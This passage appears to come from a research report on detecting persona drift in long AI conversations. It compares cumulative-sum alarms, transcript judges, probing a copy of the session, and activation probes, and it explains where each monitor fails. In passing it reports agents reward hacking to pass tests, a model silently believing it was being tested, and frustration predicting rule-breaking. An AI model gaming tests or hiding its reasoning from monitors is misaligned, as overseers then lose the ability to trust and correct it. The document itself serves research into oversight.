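A modest increase in variation causes so many false alarms that the original alarm level becomes almost useless. Doubling the level removes most of them but also doubles the detection time. Lowering the single-message threshold instead would not work well. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a threshold of 0.30 would flag 63% of drifted replies but also 25% of normal ones.

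Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high if drift is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations drifts and each conversation has 100 turns. In a million conversations, the monitor would find at most 1,000 real cases and raise more than 10,000 false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that every conversation has the same normal average. If a user is writing a crime novel with the model, good replies might average 0.30. The total would then reach 0.50 on the 25th turn, even though the model had not drifted.

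### How running scores perform in tests

Running scores can work well over short stretches of text. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes a detector for the point in an answer where a model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a learned version of the cumulative sum raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simple detector that judged each token separately. But the 11 to 13 tokens are an average over only the cases the detector caught.

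Changes over a whole conversation seem harder to detect. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B track changing quantities, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, for 100 turns. A separate program calculated the correct answer at every turn. With the full conversation in the context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even when the questions did not get harder, so a monitor would have had no stable period to use as a baseline.

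Measures that do not require the correct answer gave little warning. While GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its score for logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and the similarity between repeated replies to the same message rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model can reason consistently from a wrong total, and it might also be very consistent after settling into a new character, so consistency with recent replies is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

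Şenol also tested alarms under easier conditions. He replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current quantities, which kept accuracy stable, and then changed the difficulty of the questions partway through. A cumulative sum of correct and incorrect answers, with an alarm threshold chosen using GPT-4o-mini, detected the change in 13 of 18 conversations with that model and raised no false alarms in 12 conversations without a change. At the same threshold, it detected the change in 14 of 18 Llama conversations but raised false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged ones. A cumulative sum of logical coherence, which a deployed system could calculate without an answer key, detected the change in only 5 of 18 conversations with GPT-4o-mini, 5 with Llama and 8 with Gemma.

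Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains little data. If a monitor compares the average of *n* right-or-wrong answers with a threshold, the smallest drop in accuracy it can reliably detect is

smallest drop = (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.842 × σ₁) ÷ √*n*

σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop, each equal to √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for accuracy *p*. The two constants correspond to a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. If a model starts at 80% accuracy, a window of 20 answers is enough to detect a drop of 24 percentage points or more. Checking repeatedly as the conversation continues requires a stricter threshold, which raises the minimum to 38 points. A graded score can carry more information per turn than a right-or-wrong answer, so a drift monitor that uses graded scores might detect somewhat smaller changes.

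Şenol recommends pooling conversations. Pooling 18 of them lowers the minimum to 5 points for a single check and 9 for repeated checks. This should help a company notice a faulty model update that affects many users at once, but it would do little for one person whose conversation has drifted, because the normal conversations in the pool would hide the change.

Results can also vary considerably between datasets. *KAISEN* (2026) uses cumulative sums to monitor the fairness of models that predict patients' health risks. At one alarm level, the monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial changes and raised 27 false alarms. All 27 false alarms came from the 16 runs that shared one random seed, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from the 16 runs that shared another. *KAISEN* recommends no default alarm level, and instead advises choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrating the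 alarm on normal data from the population it will monitor.

### Disagreement about whether a persona has held

The usefulness of a running total depends on the score it adds up, and two reasonable scores can give different results about whether anything has changed. In *Best friends, not forever*, Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) describe ANCHOR, their July 2026 evaluation of AI companions, which covered 2,008 conversations with 27 personas. They found that questionnaires and turn-by-turn judgments gave different results about whether a persona had stayed consistent.

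A questionnaire records how a model describes itself, while a judge assesses how it behaves. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) warns that human personality questionnaires do not transfer reliably to language models, and that a persona can change how an agent sounds without changing what it does. A companion might still describe itself as patient after its replies have become curt. A judge can also be wrong, for example by mistaking a suitably serious reply to bad news for the loss of a cheerful character.

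Judges' scores agree more when averaged over a whole conversation than on single turns. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether models encourage parasocial behavior, which is one-sided emotional attachment to a chatbot, using 800 scripted conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. Two judges scored individual turns. When their scores were averaged over each conversation, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.80 on the overall measure. Agreement on individual turns was lower. Averaging reduces noise, but it also hides when a change happened. If a model drifts only in the last 3 of 12 turns, the average still includes 9 normal ones.

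Small choices in a score's design can matter as much as the type of score. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a persona-drift detector that compares the text of prompts with example texts. When the examples were maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness", the detector's AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Rewriting the examples to resemble real tasks raised it to 0.79. A better embedding model and ten examples of harmless prompts that were easy to misjudge raised it further, to 0.92.

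At its best threshold, this detector classified 84% of a balanced test set correctly. If its errors were split evenly between the two classes, it would wrongly flag 16% of normal prompts, far too many for a problem that affects few conversations. The test also used separate prompts, so it does not show how early the detector would detect a gradual change.

### Comparing the monitoring designs

A monitor can have a judge read the whole transcript, keep a running score, put unrelated questions to a copy of the session, or track a projection across turns. These designs differ in what they need and what they cost:

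| Design | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the transcript | The full text | A model call per check, which grows with the length of the text |
| Running score | A score for each reply and a normal baseline | One score per turn, while the running total costs almost nothing |
| Questions to a copy | The ability to run the same model on the same context | Several extra replies per check, and a judge to score them |
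| Projection across turns | Access to activations | A small calculation per reply |

**A judge that reads the transcript** can detect omissions and compare the latest reply with the first, which none of the other designs does directly. The amount of text to read limits how often it can run. At 300 words per turn, reading a 100-turn conversation once at the end takes 30,000 words of reading, while rereading everything after each turn takes about 1.5 million.

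Judges may also get worse as transcripts grow. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that two of seven monitoring models were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. The Roblox researchers limited their conversations to 50 lines partly because models tend to neglect information in the middle of long texts. Splitting a long conversation into short pieces avoids that problem, but a judge that sees one piece at a time can miss a slow change that spans several.

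Developers also use judges to test long conversations before releasing a model, as in Anthropic's conversations between copies of a model and OpenAI's tests on self-harm and suicide. In *CoMPASS*, conversations with Claude Haiku almost always ended early after repeated refusals, while those with Gemini almost always continued through the full escalation. Tests like these can identify a model that is likely to drift, but they can't show which of its later conversations have gone wrong.

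A running score takes little enough compute to update on every turn, so it can be used to decide when a check that needs more compute is worthwhile. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) does this for agents, using cumulative-sum alarms calibrated only on successful runs, which removes the need for examples of failure, and a language-model judge for cases that need a closer look. In the invented example with a million conversations, the judge would read only about 12,500 of them. It could reject most of the false alarms, but it could not catch any drift that the running score had missed.

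Putting questions to a copy of the session comes closest to measuring a state shift, because the questions are unrelated to the current task. Ding and colleagues used this method to compare models, but a monitor would have to judge each session, which is much harder. At a single point, the margin of error was at least as large as the whole drift gap of many models. More questions would reduce the error but take more compute. A provider that keeps the session's key-value cache could avoid processing the long context again for each question.

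The answers also need a baseline. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating dialogues with stable personas, asks the same questions before and during a conversation and calculates

drift at turn *t* = 1 − cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer at turn *t* and the first answer

This does not require a judge. But an answer's wording can change while its meaning stays the same, and the formula doesn't distinguish harmful changes from appropriate ones. For example, a character who learns during the conversation that a relative is ill should have different concerns afterward.

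**Tracking a projection** doesn't require asking the model questions, and it takes very little computation once a system is reading activations. The threshold that Lu and colleagues chose for activation capping would make a poor alarm because many ordinary replies would fall below it. An alarm would need a lower threshold or a running total. The topic could still trigger either one without any drift, since a harmless discussion of machine consciousness may also lower the projection.

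The Assistant Axis also captures only part of a model's internal activity. In 18,777 replies from a chat dataset, Lu and colleagues found that all the main directions separating characters together explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the reply. A reply's position on the axis was at best moderately useful for predicting whether the next reply would be harmful. Some probes also invert during a conversation, which would make the monitor's readings wrong.

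### Where internal monitoring stands

Companies already use activation monitors, mainly to look for deliberate misbehavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies agents that cheat to pass a test without doing the intended task. The researchers found a direction for this behavior by taking the difference between average activations on simple programming examples, much as Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis. Goodfire's probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agent's written reasoning.

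Goodfire sells monitoring tools, so it has an interest in this result, but its argument about cost is reasonable. An Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts, which is far too many for people to read and would be very expensive to have a language model read. The results may not carry over to drift, which is probably much rarer in ordinary conversations than cheating was in Goodfire's tests. The three open models it tested cheated in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. When misbehavior is that common, most alarms will be correct even if the probe makes many mistakes.

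Another approach translates activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. For the reconstruction to improve, the description must contain more information about the activation. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, though they became more informative as training continued.

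Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not write this down. Unlike a probe, the tool does not require anyone to decide beforehand which trait to look for. This could be useful for detecting drift, because a long conversation may bring out a character that the developers did not expect.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, explains that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Monitors that read only text may therefore become less effective. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the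 team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

Outside research supports that caution. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a language-model judge had to distinguish a true account of a transcript from versions with one or two false claims. When the judge could read the transcript, it closed more than 90% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score. When it had only the activations translated into text, it closed about 12% of the gap for a Qwen model and 25% for a Gemma model.

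This test favors the transcript, because the accounts described what was in it. Activations could still be more useful when a change does not yet show in the text. For example, probe readings of Gemma's frustration helped predict rule-breaking, while its visible tone did not.
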